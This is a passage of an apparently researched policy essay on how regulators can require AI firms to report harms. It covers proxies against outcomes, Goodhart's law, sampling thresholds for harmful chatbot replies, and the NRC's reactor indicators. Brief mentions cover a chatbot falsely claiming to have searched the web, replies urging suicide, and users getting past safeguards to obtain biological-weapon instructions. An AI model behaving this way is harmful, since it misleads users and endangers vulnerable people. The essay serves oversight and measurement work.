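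Researchers can also ask how much a proxy must change before the change is evidence about the harm. Weir and Taylor describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that justifies a conclusion about the outcome. If a regulator found that injuries reliably fell only when harmful replies fell by at least 30%, it should not treat a 10% fall in harmful replies as evidence of fewer injuries.

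Even a proxy that passes every step can later stop tracking the harm. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until the disease worsened was once a strong surrogate for survival, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 across 10 trials. A later analysis of 22 trials put it at 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link weakened because doctors had gained better treatments for patients whose disease had worsened. Similarly, if a chatbot firm starts connecting users to counsellors after a harmful reply, such replies may lead to fewer injuries than before, and the regulator will need new data to learn how many.

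## Deciding which measures to require for which harm

A regulator may need years of data to find out whether a proxy tracks a harm, but it has to write the reporting rules before then. It can require firms to report mainly outcomes, mainly proxies, or a mixture that depends on the harm.

### The case for outcomes

The argument for requiring direct outcome measures has three premises:

1. Reporting exists to reduce harm.
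2. A proxy can improve while the harm does not.
3. Firms optimise whatever they have to report.

Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, support the idea that reporting exists to reduce harm. They argue that nobody can tell whether AI rules work unless somebody monitors incidents and impacts. Reports also help legislators write future laws. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's SB 53 as a law meant to produce evidence for later policy. Legislators presumably want better laws to prevent harm, so this use of reports also fits the idea, although the reports help indirectly.

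*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for cases where a proxy looks good but the real result is bad, such as when AI-written software passes its tests but is insecure or hard to maintain. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) evaluated the same model using a conventional attack success rate and a stricter measure of harmful content, and got very different figures.

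Cancer researchers have shown that a few of their proxies work, but hardly anyone has checked the proxies used in AI. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) reviewed measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles and found little documentation of how those measures relate to the harms users experience. The measures may still be useful, but the lack of documentation is a good reason to require a firm to justify a proxy before relying on it.

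### Goodhart's law

The claim that firms optimise what they report is a version of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the law to Goodhart's observation that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once people used them for control. Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies the law to compliance, where firms may optimise the required metric instead of the outcome it is meant to represent.

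In the invented service, 5% of conversations with signs of suicidal intent contain a harmful reply. Suppose the firm's grader catches 80% of these and makes no false accusations, so the firm reports 4%. It could then get the reported rate down to 2% in two ways:

- It retrains the model, and the true rate falls from 5% to 2.5%.
- It switches to a grader that catches only 40% of harmful replies, and the true rate stays at 5%.

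A regulator who sees only the reported rate can't tell these apart, and the second is much less work.

How much damage optimising a proxy does depends on the opportunities for cheating. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses mathematical results about a proxy that differs from the true goal by some error. If extreme values of the goal are more likely than extreme errors, optimising the proxy remains useful ("benign Goodhart"). As extreme errors become more likely, optimisation becomes useless ("weak") and then harmful ("strong"). Researchers have proved this only for certain probability distributions, but it suggests that a regulator should be most suspicious of a large improvement when a firm has an easy way to fake one.

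Regulators sometimes want firms to optimise for a measure. In *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, Buckley, Byrne and colleagues describe how carmakers brought anti-lock brakes to the New Car Assessment Programs, which publish safety ratings. Cars with the brakes scored better, and regulators eventually made the brakes compulsory. But another carmaker, Volkswagen, cheated on emissions tests. To make cheating harder, Buckley and colleagues recommend testing AI systems on data the firms have never seen.

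Firms can game outcome measures too. The invented firm could lower the injury count among its users by closing the account of anyone who mentions suicide, even if those people came to harm elsewhere. But hospitals would hold the injury records, so the firm would have fewer ways to influence them than it would have to influence a grader it had chosen. Goodhart's law is a reason to prefer figures that someone outside the firm holds or checks, whether they are outcome measures or proxies.

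### The case for proxies

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. Some harms are too rare or too grave to wait for.
2. Firms can observe proxies and act on them.
3. Proxies arrive early.
4. Outcomes have many causes.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper et al., 2025) argues against waiting for proof. It cites the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings before the tenth. It also quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at a tobacco company, who came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

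Others think it is a mistake to act on risks that nobody has observed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, argue that there are no past data to calibrate predictions about very advanced AI. Governor Gavin Newsom called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed California's earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047.

Casper and colleagues reply by distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to delay the ban, but it is a reason to introduce the labels sooner. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules for AI, including incident reports and regular reports on how people use models and with what effects.

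This argument for reporting duties is convincing, but it doesn't justify trusting proxies. Casper and colleagues themselves say that benchmarks are often poor proxies for real-world impacts, and they cite a study in which many safety benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general ability.

The two camps also disagree less than it seems. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for strong evidence before adopting highly committal policies. But in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also recommend policies that generate evidence. Both camps would support reporting rules now. They seem to differ mainly on how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what firms can do.

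Proxies are practical to require because firms already have them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that firms produce much of this information for their own use, so sharing it costs less. Firms also have more control over proxies than over the harm itself. A firm can retrain a model that gives harmful replies, but it can't control whether a user's friend calls at the right moment. However, easy measurements can crowd out important ones. Casper and colleagues give the example of language models that have learned not to insult a demographic group but still associate it with negative ideas. A regulator can reduce this problem by choosing proxies close to the harm. For example, a firm has as much control over its rate of harmful replies as over its count of crisis messages, and the rate is far more informative.

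Early figures are useful as warnings. Bommasani and colleagues call pre-release tests early indicators of a model's effects on society, but they worry that people may read them as assurances of safety. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, adds that a summary rating such as "low" or "medium" risk is of little use unless outside experts can examine and repeat the test. A sensible rule would require an investigation after a bad early result but would not let a good one end the monitoring.

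The last premise, that outcomes have many causes, is true. People fall ill after a vaccination for unrelated reasons, and some chatbot users who injure themselves would have done so without the chatbot. But a firm could use this as an excuse indefinitely. Casper and colleagues describe how industries used scientific doubt to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain and climate change. It is better to collect outcome data with a comparison group, and that work suits researchers or the state more than a firm's compliance staff.

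### Standard measures and incident reports

Firms that choose their own definitions can make almost any proxy look good. Buckley and colleagues propose that each authority keep a catalogue of standard measures for each intended use of AI and decide which are mandatory. An authority might require fairness measures for hiring software, for example, or miles without a crash in representative conditions for self-driving cars. Results would go into a public register, and a suspicious figure could lead to a closer audit.

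*Position* (2026), a paper on international AI standards, proposes a minimum set of metrics that authorities can compare across countries. Each country could still set its own legal limits. A shared set would be much better than rules that let each provider choose what to count, although authorities would have to update the definitions as products change.

A catalogue covers only the harms somebody thought to include. Bommasani and colleagues see incident reporting, which they call by the medical term "adverse event reporting", as a way to discover the others. They recommend mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users, starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it after regular reviews. New York will have a similar system from January 2027. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), developers will have 72 hours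 to report a critical safety incident, and members of the public can report suspected ones.

Compliance may be poor even when reporting is mandatory. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of this from reports of vaccine reactions. They suggest that reporting works best where firms and regulators both want to know about a risk, or where the law gives firms some protection.

One proposal is that developers could be exempt from some mandatory reporting if they test a model thoroughly before release and publish a summary. This would reward testing, but it is risky because it would replace information about outcomes with a proxy. OpenAI's tests with hard prompts often failed to predict even the direction in which real behaviour would change, so a good test result is a weak reason to stop looking for incidents. It would be safer to exempt developers from reporting known, minor faults than from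 reporting injuries.

### Four kinds of harm

Crashes are frequent and visible, so a regulator can rely mainly on outcomes. Police, insurers and other drivers often know about a crash even if the firm doesn't report it. The useful measure is injury crashes per million miles, with miles broken down by road type and weather. Buckley and colleagues warn that some self-driving systems drive in near-perfect conditions or switch off just before a crash. A crash should therefore count if the system was driving shortly beforehand. Data on system failures and hard braking can help engineers find faults between crashes, but regulators shouldn't use it to rank firms by safety, as California's experience with disengagement reports shows.

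Harmful replies about self-harm are also frequent, but outsiders can't see them and few users complain. The best regular measure is the behaviour rate, which the firm estimates from a random sample and outside reviewers check. CDT recommends reports at regular intervals as well as at major releases, because many small updates can add up to a large change. Reporting the rate quarterly would follow this recommendation. The firm should also report the number of relevant conversations and any injury that somebody has linked to a reply. The report can still include counts of crisis messages, but only as a sign that the filter is running.

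The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that New York already requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation. Operators can use this detection as a starting point for drawing the sample, but it doesn't measure how often replies are harmful.

For biological misuse, a count of outcomes would be useless for most of the time that it mattered. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year. The chance of ten years without one is:

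0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

Ten years without an attack would therefore be normal even if the danger were real, and waiting for better data would mean waiting for an attack. Regulators have to rely on proxies here, so they should ask for several that can fail in different ways, such as red-team results with details of the testers' skills and time, trials of whether current models help beginners in a laboratory, and reports of near misses, such as a user getting past the safeguards and receiving usable instructions. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious near misses as well as incidents.

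New York's law will require some of this reporting. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, Infobae reports. These summaries will cover use by a developer's staff and internal agents, but not by a stranger who asks the public version for help.

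Unfair hiring is different again because the harm is spread over many decisions. A rejected applicant can't see who else applied, so nobody may notice an incident to report. The pattern appears only when somebody adds up the decisions. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply through a screening tool, which passes 200 of the men and 140 of the women:

14% ÷ 20% = 0.7

American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, so if a screening tool passes women at less than 0.8 times the rate for men, that is a reason to investigate. But a firm with equal numbers of male and female applicants could raise this ratio to 0.9 by passing 180 women and 200 men, then offer jobs to only 24 women and 40 men, a final ratio of 0.6. The report therefore has to cover offers as well as screening.

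The ratio is still a proxy, because the two groups might differ in their qualifications. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which classifiers pass a test for equal group results while still discriminating through other information, such as a postcode that reveals race. Buckley and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly each input affects the decision. A regulator could also send the tool matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. It would need about 1,400 applications with each set of names to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between pass rates of 20% and 16%, but software can submit them with little effort.

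New York City already requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, with the results posted on the employer's website. Buckley and colleagues object that the law does little to help people compare systems. They also note that a 2025 executive order seeks to end federal liability based on unequal results between groups, which makes the other two measures more useful in the United States.

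| Kind of harm | Main measure | Supporting measures | Why this mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and visible (crashes) | Injury crashes per million miles, by driving conditions | System failures, hard braking | Others can see the harm, and it happens often enough to count |
| Frequent and private (harmful replies about self-harm) | Behaviour rate from a random sample, with outside checks | Number of relevant conversations, linked injuries, occasional hospital studies | The firm holds the conversations, and hospitals hold the injury records |
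| Rare and catastrophic (biological misuse) | Detailed red-team results and laboratory trials | Near misses with independent investigation | A count of zero proves little, and one event is too many |
| Spread across many decisions (unfair hiring) | Screening and offer rates by group | Matched applications, influence of each input | Applicants can't see the pattern in their own cases |

### Accepting a proxy for a fixed period

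Two of the four mixes rely on proxies that nobody has properly tested against the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may get hurt. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends acting on the best available evidence, stating the uncertainties, monitoring the results and revising the rules.

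A fixed period of acceptance, like the one that American drug regulators use, would turn this advice into a procedure. A regulator could accept the invented firm's rate of harmful replies for three years if a study of injuries had already started. During that time the firm would report the rate every quarter, along with the date of each change to its model, and researchers would collect hospital data. At the end, the regulator would decide among three results:

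- **The proxy predicted injuries.** The regulator renews its acceptance and sets a date for the next check.
- **The proxy did not predict injuries.** The firm may no longer cite it as evidence of safety.
- **The study was inconclusive.** The regulator grants one extension if the study is on schedule, and otherwise treats the proxy as unproven.

How long a study should run depends on which measures it compares. A firm can compare test results with real replies within weeks of a release, but a service the size of the hypothetical one could need several years to compare replies with injuries.

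AI products also change faster than drugs. OpenAI changed models three times in the seven months covered by its deployment simulation. At that pace it would make about 15 changes in three years, so a study of any one version would probably finish after the firm had replaced it. Frequent changes are less of a problem for testing the proxy, because each one lets researchers check again whether the proxy and the harm change together.

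Several firms could pool their data to get an answer sooner. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* proposes a shared repository that would publish basic facts about each deployment and limit outcome data to approved users. Researchers could then check proxies across organisations without seeing raw user data. The state would be a better host than an industry group because it can require hospitals to take part and does not sell the products being assessed.

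The main weakness of this approach is delay. A firm that does well on a proxy has little reason to finish a study that might discredit it, and drug companies often finish confirmatory trials late. An automatic end date for the proxy would help, as would a fee that pays for an independent study. Without an end date, a bad proxy can stay in use for years, as in California, which collected disengagement reports for more than a decade before dropping them.

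A regulator can stop accepting a proxy and still collect it. If the hypothetical firm's rate of harmful replies turned out not to predict injuries, for example, the regulator might still want the rate as a warning of sudden changes.

An outcome study could confirm the proxy for biological misuse only after a series of disasters. The requirement's end date would instead force a review of whether the tests still suit current models and whether their results match those of new laboratory trials.

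### Cost to small firms

Sampling is relatively expensive for a small firm because the number of labels needed depends on the precision required, not on the number of users. The invented firm needs about 12,500 labels from its flagged conversations. A service one-hundredth the size would get about 590 flags a week. It would have to read all of them for 21 weeks to estimate its rate as precisely, and monitoring would cost 100 times as much per conversation.

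Incident reports are cheaper for firms because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a firm pays for one only when an incident occurs. But the authority still has to read every report, and Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the American cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory incident reports.

Lawmakers often reduce the reporting burden by exempting small firms. American workplace safety rules excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury logs. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, all developers of frontier models will have to report critical safety incidents, but only those with revenue above $500 million will have to register, publish a safety framework and send regular risk summaries.

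Revenue gives a reasonable idea of what a firm can afford, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous the firm's AI models are. Matias and Zhang describe a demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly downloadable AI models to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Small developers should therefore still report serious incidents, even if they don't have to estimate behaviour rates. For chatbots, the duty to sample could begin at a certain number of users, and smaller services could report yearly instead of quarterly. Buckley and colleagues suggest that an authority could also run automated tests itself to reduce firms' costs.

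### Publication or confidential filing

Publishing the figures lets researchers find mistakes and lets customers choose safer products. Bommasani and colleagues think it also makes people more likely to act on the information. But CDT warns that vague duties lead to "transparency-washing", in which firms make token disclosures that change nothing.

Publishing a detailed account of how a tester got biological instructions from a model could help others get them. Firms also worry about trade secrets, and a report about one user's death could identify the user. Bot Mutiny reports that New York's incident reports will be exempt from the state's public-records law. This protects sensitive details, but outsiders won't be able to check whether the state acted on a report.

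A compromise is to publish combined figures. Britain's statistics office receives anonymised payment data from card companies and publishes them for research, as Stein and Dunlop point out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that governments collect some figures from AI developers in confidence, perhaps as totals for the industry. Combined figures work less well when there are few firms. If one of five developers had ten serious control failures and the others had none, the public would see an average of two and couldn't tell which firm to worry about.

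Whether information is published or given only to the authority should depend on its type. Crash rates, behaviour rates and hiring ratios can be published for each firm, with the definitions and error rates needed to interpret them. Working attacks, personal details and raw conversations should go only to the authority. For serious incidents, the authority could publish an anonymised summary once the firms concerned have fixed the weakness.

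In the United States, a reporting duty can also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Bommasani and colleagues say courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". CDT cites *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case about a California law that made social media firms report how they moderated content such as hate speech. A count of crashes is clearly factual, but a firm could argue that calling a reply "harmful" is an opinion. A narrow definition, such as "describes a method of suicide", would be easier to defend in court and would make firms' rates easier to compare.

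### Candid reports and lawsuits

A firm that looks carefully for harm creates evidence that people can use against it. Suppose two firms' chatbots each give harmful replies in 5% of the relevant conversations. If one firm's grader detects 90% of those replies and the other's detects 40%, the firms report rates of 4.5% and 2%. The more careful firm looks worse, and a plaintiff's lawyer can quote its higher rate.

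Casper and colleagues show that this incentive is real. They quote legal guidance that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, and cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case in which internal documents hurt the company in court. They propose making documentation mandatory and letting courts compare a firm's records with those of its competitors. A firm could not then protect itself by keeping no records, and poor records would count against it. Bommasani and colleagues add that verified disclosure could reduce a firm's legal risk, because the firm could show that it had followed good practice.

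Both arguments are stronger for regular figures than for single incidents. If every firm has to report a behaviour rate and outside reviewers check each firm's grader, a careful firm loses much less by being honest. But a firm that discovers a near miss may be the only one that knows about it, which would make a duty to report it hard to enforce.

Legal protection is useful for near-miss reports. NASA collects confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator, so people can describe a mistake without sending it directly to the agency that might punish them. An AI law could similarly prevent plaintiffs from using a near-miss report as evidence but still let them obtain the underlying logs and conversations.

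Reports of actual injuries should get less protection than reports of near misses. A family whose child died after a chatbot described a suicide method has a claim that they would not have after a near miss, and the firm's report may be how they learn that the conversation took place.

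## Setting thresholds for adequate data

After choosing a measure, a regulator needs to set two separate thresholds. The action threshold is the level of the reported figure at which the firm or the regulator must act. The data adequacy threshold is the minimum quality or quantity of data required before anyone may rely on the figure.

If a regulator sets only an action threshold, a firm that should fail can improve its chance of passing by labeling fewer conversations. Suppose the invented firm must fix its chatbot if more than 3% of conversations with signs of suicidal intent contain a harmful reply, and the true rate is 5%. If the firm labels 1,900 of these conversations, it will almost certainly fail. If it labels only 50, it has a 28% chance of finding at most one harmful reply and passing with a reported rate of 2% or less. China's GB/T 45654 guards against this by setting a minimum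 number of test questions alongside its 90% limit.

The opposite mistake is to read a shortage of data as a sign of safety. Mengesha and colleagues built a tool that searches incident databases and does not report a trend if it finds fewer than three full matches in either period, which is an adequacy threshold. For chatbots and self-harm, it found two matches in 2024. A regulator who used three incidents as an action threshold would have concluded that no action was needed that year. The researchers depart slightly from their own rule when they describe the rise from two entries to 12 as consistent with their main estimate, because the tool should not report a trend from those numbers.

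With two thresholds, a report can have four results:

| | Figure below the action threshold | Figure above the action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate data** | No action | The firm must act |
| **Inadequate data** | Unknown; collect more | Act provisionally and collect more |

The regulator should compare the whole 95% interval with the action threshold. If the threshold is 3%, an interval of 4% to 6% is clearly above it. An interval of 2% to 5% is inconclusive, even if the point estimate is 3.5%.

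### Criteria for adequate data

| Criterion | What the firm should state | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of traffic | Share of conversations it could have sampled | The worst product is outside the sample |
| Sample size | Number of conversations that people labelled | A lucky small sample looks like a safe service |
| Width of the interval | The 95% interval for each figure | Readers mistake chance for a trend |
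| Detector error | Sensitivity and specificity, and when it measured them | The rate moves because the detector changed |
| Agreement between labellers | A score that allows for chance agreement | Reviewers count different things |
| Missing data | Share of sampled conversations nobody could label, and why | The missing conversations are the worst ones |
| Timeliness | Period covered and date of the report | The figure describes a model the firm has replaced |
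| Stability of definitions | Date and wording of each change | A new definition looks like a new trend |

A dataset can leave out conversations that matter for a particular harm. The OpenAI study of simulated deployments by Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT's temporary chats, which someone who wants to keep a conversation about suicide private might well choose. The researchers state their exclusions and say their rates best represent the remaining traffic, and a regulator should expect the same disclosure from a firm.

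Whether an interval is narrow enough depends on the question. If the invented firm labels 1,900 relevant conversations each quarter, its estimate of 5% has an interval of about 4% to 6%, which is narrow enough to show that the rate is above 3%. But the rate would have to rise to about 7% for the firm to have an 80% chance of detecting the change from one quarter to the next.

When a harm is rare, two reviewers agree on most conversations by chance. Suppose each reviewer marks 50 of 10,000 conversations as harmful, but only 25 of these are the same. They agree on 99.5% of the conversations, but they would have agreed on 99% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

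kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When Mengesha and colleagues asked people to pick out matching incidents, the average kappa between two people was 0.68 for chatbots and 0.56 for self-driving cars, with only three or four people labelling each topic. One comparison between a person and the language model gave a kappa of 1, but the researchers suspected that labels had leaked during the rating and did not rely on it. Regulators should also be suspicious of perfect agreement.

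Missing data can bias even a large sample. Suppose the firm draws 12,500 flagged conversations, but users have since deleted 1,000 of them. From the remaining 11,500, the firm estimates that its flagged traffic contains about 450 harmful replies a week. That estimate is correct if harmful replies are as common in the deleted conversations as in the others, but if they are five times as common, the true number is about 590.

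Timing and definitions affect comparisons between models. Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release and excluded weeks with less than half the usual sample. They still found that rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept changing the model's instructions. A single week's figure is therefore weak evidence about a new model.

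### When reviewers find nothing

A firm that finds no harmful replies in its sample still has to say how many it could have missed. The calculation is the same as for self-driving cars that have covered a distance without a death. If reviewers find none in *n* random conversations, the upper 95% bound on the share that contain one is:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The invented firm's filter leaves 9,941,050 conversations a week unflagged. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 of them and find no harmful replies. The upper bound on the harmful share is then 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%, which allows for about 2,980 missed harmful replies a week, or six times the 500 that occur on the whole service.

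If the chatbot answers missed cases no worse than the others, the unflagged conversations contain 50 harmful replies a week. A sample of 10,000 would then contain none 95% of the time. But it would also contain none 60% of the time if there were 500, so finding none does little to show whether the filter is good or bad. To bring the bound down to 500 a week, reviewers have to label about 60,000 conversations and find no harmful replies.

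The rule assumes a random sample and reviewers who notice every harmful reply. If they notice only 80%, the bound from 60,000 labels rises to about 620. If they notice every harmful reply and find one, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the bound is about 790.

Williams and colleagues had a related problem because they could not calculate the ratio between a forecast and a real rate if either was zero. They added half a case to each count and one conversation to each sample. This adjustment is reasonable for comparing forecasts, but a regulator should not accept the result as an estimate of harm. For a sample of 10,000 conversations with no cases, the adjustment gives about 500 missed replies a week, a number that comes entirely from the size of the sample.

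### Sample size and severity

A regulator can also start from the smallest rate of harm that it wants to detect:

labels needed = 3 ÷ (smallest rate × share of cases that reviewers notice)

This gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 cases, so it needs 32 times as many labels.

OpenAI's researchers set a minimum rate before looking at their results, predicting that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above about 0.003%. According to the formula, checking this takes about 100,000 conversations and a perfect detector. On the invented service, 0.003% is 300 conversations a week. That might be acceptable if the chatbot is falsely claiming to have searched the web, but not if it is urging people to kill themselves.

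The regulator should therefore decide how many undetected cases to accept based on the severity of the harm. The tolerances in the table are invented, and the label counts are for unflagged conversations and assume that reviewers make no errors.

| Kind of reply | Undetected cases tolerated per week | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the crisis line | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Describes a method of suicide | 500 | 60,000 |
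| Urges the user to attempt suicide | 50 | 600,000 |
| Gives usable instructions for a biological weapon | Fewer than 1 | 9.4 million |

Sampling is impractical for the last row, because reviewers would have to read 95% of the conversations to have a 95% chance of finding a single case. The regulator has to rely on red-team tests and on filters that screen every conversation. For severe harms, it can also ask for 99% confidence instead of 95%, which replaces the 3 with 4.6 and raises the number of labels needed in the second row to about 92,000.

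Small firms need far fewer labels if the regulator states its tolerance as a count rather than a rate. A service one-hundredth the size would need only about 600 labels to show that it missed fewer than 500 harmful replies a week, but 500 would be far too many for so few conversations. Holding both services to the same rate would require 60,000 labels from each. One compromise is to set a looser rate for small services, since fewer people use them.

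Firms can spread the labeling over time. If the hypothetical firm labels 60,000 unflagged conversations over a quarter instead of a week, it needs about four full-time reviewers at two minutes per conversation. The bound of 500 then applies to the weekly average. A single week with several thousand harmful replies could still go unnoticed, so the firm also needs its daily safeguard counts.

### Evidence tiers and abstention

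For many harms nobody has a random sample. Mengesha and colleagues sort the available evidence into four tiers:

1. **Direct measurement.** An authoritative source, such as a register of crashes, gives the figure.
2. **Combined proxies.** The analyst builds an estimate from several partial sources.
3. **Expert judgement.** Experts give a plausible range because no data support even a rough estimate.
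4. **Abstention.** The analyst gives no estimate.

They abstain if the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, or if the experts cannot agree. A trend in harm per use needs figures for both harm and exposure, and they give the trend the lower of the two confidence ratings. They have only medium confidence in the falling crash rate for self-driving cars because the mileage is an estimate.

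Several of their worked cases end in abstention. For wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition error, they found a handful of documented cases a year and about 60,000 searches by federal agencies over several years, a gap of four orders of magnitude. These numbers aren't really the ends of one range, because the question concerned state and local police, who run most of the searches. But abstaining still seems right, since nobody systematically counts those searches.

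Another case, on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms, failed because of missing data. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. In both years the size of the firm was unknown for more than two-thirds of the breaches. The apparent fall at large firms could easily have come from a change in which organisations contributed data.

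The case on deepfake investment scams lacked a stable definition. The FBI's report for 2025 was its first with a section on AI. About 4,400 investment fraud complaints that year mentioned AI, but there was no comparable figure for 2024. By one estimate, fewer than 5% of fraud victims complain to the authorities or a consumer body, but that estimate is based on surveys from 2005 to 2017.

The limit of two orders of magnitude is too generous for most regulatory decisions. It would allow a range of 60 to 5,000 harmful replies a week, which would not help a regulator whose threshold for action was 500. A better test is whether the regulator would make the same decision at both ends of the range. A range of 600 to 50,000 passes this test because both ends are above the threshold, while a range of 400 to 600 fails because the threshold lies within it.

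### Colour bands for American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used banded indicators since 2000. Every quarter each plant reports figures such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns, and the NRC gives each figure a colour. It uses the same colours for faults that its inspectors find. The table combines the NRC's definitions of the colours for inspection findings with the responses in its inspection manual.

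| Colour | An inspection finding means | An indicator leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low safety significance | No extra oversight |
| White | Low to moderate significance | Possibly more oversight |
| Yellow | Substantial significance | Specific action by the NRC |
| Red | High significance | Treatment as an unacceptable loss of safety margin |

Plant operators know in advance how the NRC will respond to each colour. A plant with one white result gets an additional inspection, and a plant with a red result gets the most intensive inspection. Before 2000, critics complained that the NRC's judgements were subjective and varied between regions.

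According to *Reactor Oversight Process*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, the NRC set the threshold between green and white so that 95% of reactors would be green based on past performance. It set the higher thresholds mostly by risk, but set none for some indicators because it could not tie them to risk data.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked how the bands had worked. Its 2006 report, *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed*, covers 103 plants from 2001 to 2005.

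| | Indicator reports | Inspection findings |
|---|---|---|
| Total | More than 30,000 | More than 4,000 |
| White | 156 | 86 |
| Yellow | 0 | 7 |
| Red | 0 | 5 |

The indicators barely distinguished between plants. The NRC had expected about 5% of plants to fall outside the green range on each indicator, but fewer than 1% did. Four of the 15 indicators were green for every plant in every quarter, and 46 plants never had an indicator outside green. Inspections added a lot of information. Using both indicators and inspections, the NRC gave extra oversight to 79 plants at some point and none to the other 24.

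A green rating did not always mean that a plant's systems were working. At one plant the indicator for the emergency alert system was always green, although inspectors noted that the system did not always function. Inspections also missed problems. According to a statement at a US House of Representatives hearing, inspectors had rated the Davis-Besse plant green in every area until early 2002, when a very large hole was found in the lid of its reactor vessel.

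Industry officials told GAO that the plants' indicators were green because the plants were well run. Several plant managers said they watched the thresholds closely and often acted well before an indicator crossed one. This could mean that plants were managing the indicators rather than safety, an example of Goodhart's law, or that the thresholds were prompting early action as intended. An NRC paper records the argument that the thresholds had led plants to make safety improvements that the data did not capture, but the agency's staff still wanted the indicators to be better at identifying plants in decline.

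Later data support the industry's position on average safety. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that the yearly number of indicators outside green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. Events that could have led to a serious accident also fell by about 60% over 25 years, and emergency shutdowns since 2020 have run at about half their early level. So the indicators probably turned green partly because plants became safer, but they still do little to distinguish one plant from another. *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, lists 90 of 95 reactors in the top category for 2025 and five in the second.

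An AI regulator should copy the NRC's fixed responses but not the way it drew its green line. A line based on past performance would put 95% of chatbots in green even if all of them were dangerous. The line should be based on harm, as the NRC's higher lines mostly are. Until somebody has linked a rate of harmful replies to injuries, one provisional line is more honest than four colours that suggest a precise scale of risk. If nobody crosses the line for two years, the regulator should check whether it is too lenient.

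The NRC is also reconsidering how it checks the plants' figures. Its inspectors have verified them once a year, but in February 2026 its staff proposed ending this separate inspection and moving the important parts into other work. They argued that the inspection had found few errors and that very few errors changed a plant's level of oversight. In March the agency voted for a leaner system, which, together with other changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Few errors may mean that the checks are unnecessary, or that plants report carefully because somebody checks. With 25 years of data, the NRC can perhaps take the risk of checking less, but an AI regulator has no such record and should not.

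### Responses to inadequate data

If a firm's data fall short, the regulator can respond in four ways, and it can combine them.

When the data are inadequate, a public register should always list the figure as unknown, because a blank or a zero looks like good news. Mengesha and colleagues treat "unclassifiable" as a finding because it shows policymakers which data to collect.

Requiring a larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. Doubling the invented firm's sample would narrow its interval, but would not correct for harmful replies that reviewers missed or business traffic that the firm could not sample. An outside audit would better address doubts about how the firm chose or labelled its conversations.

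With a cautious default, the regulator assumes the worst value consistent with the data. If reviewers find no harmful replies in the unflagged conversations, the regulator would assume 2,980 missed harmful replies per week if they label 10,000 conversations, 990 if they label 30,000 and 500 if they label 60,000. The firm can lower this figure by labelling more conversations, which reverses the incentive in the example of the 50 conversations. For a severe harm, the default could require the firm to switch off a feature until it has adequate data.

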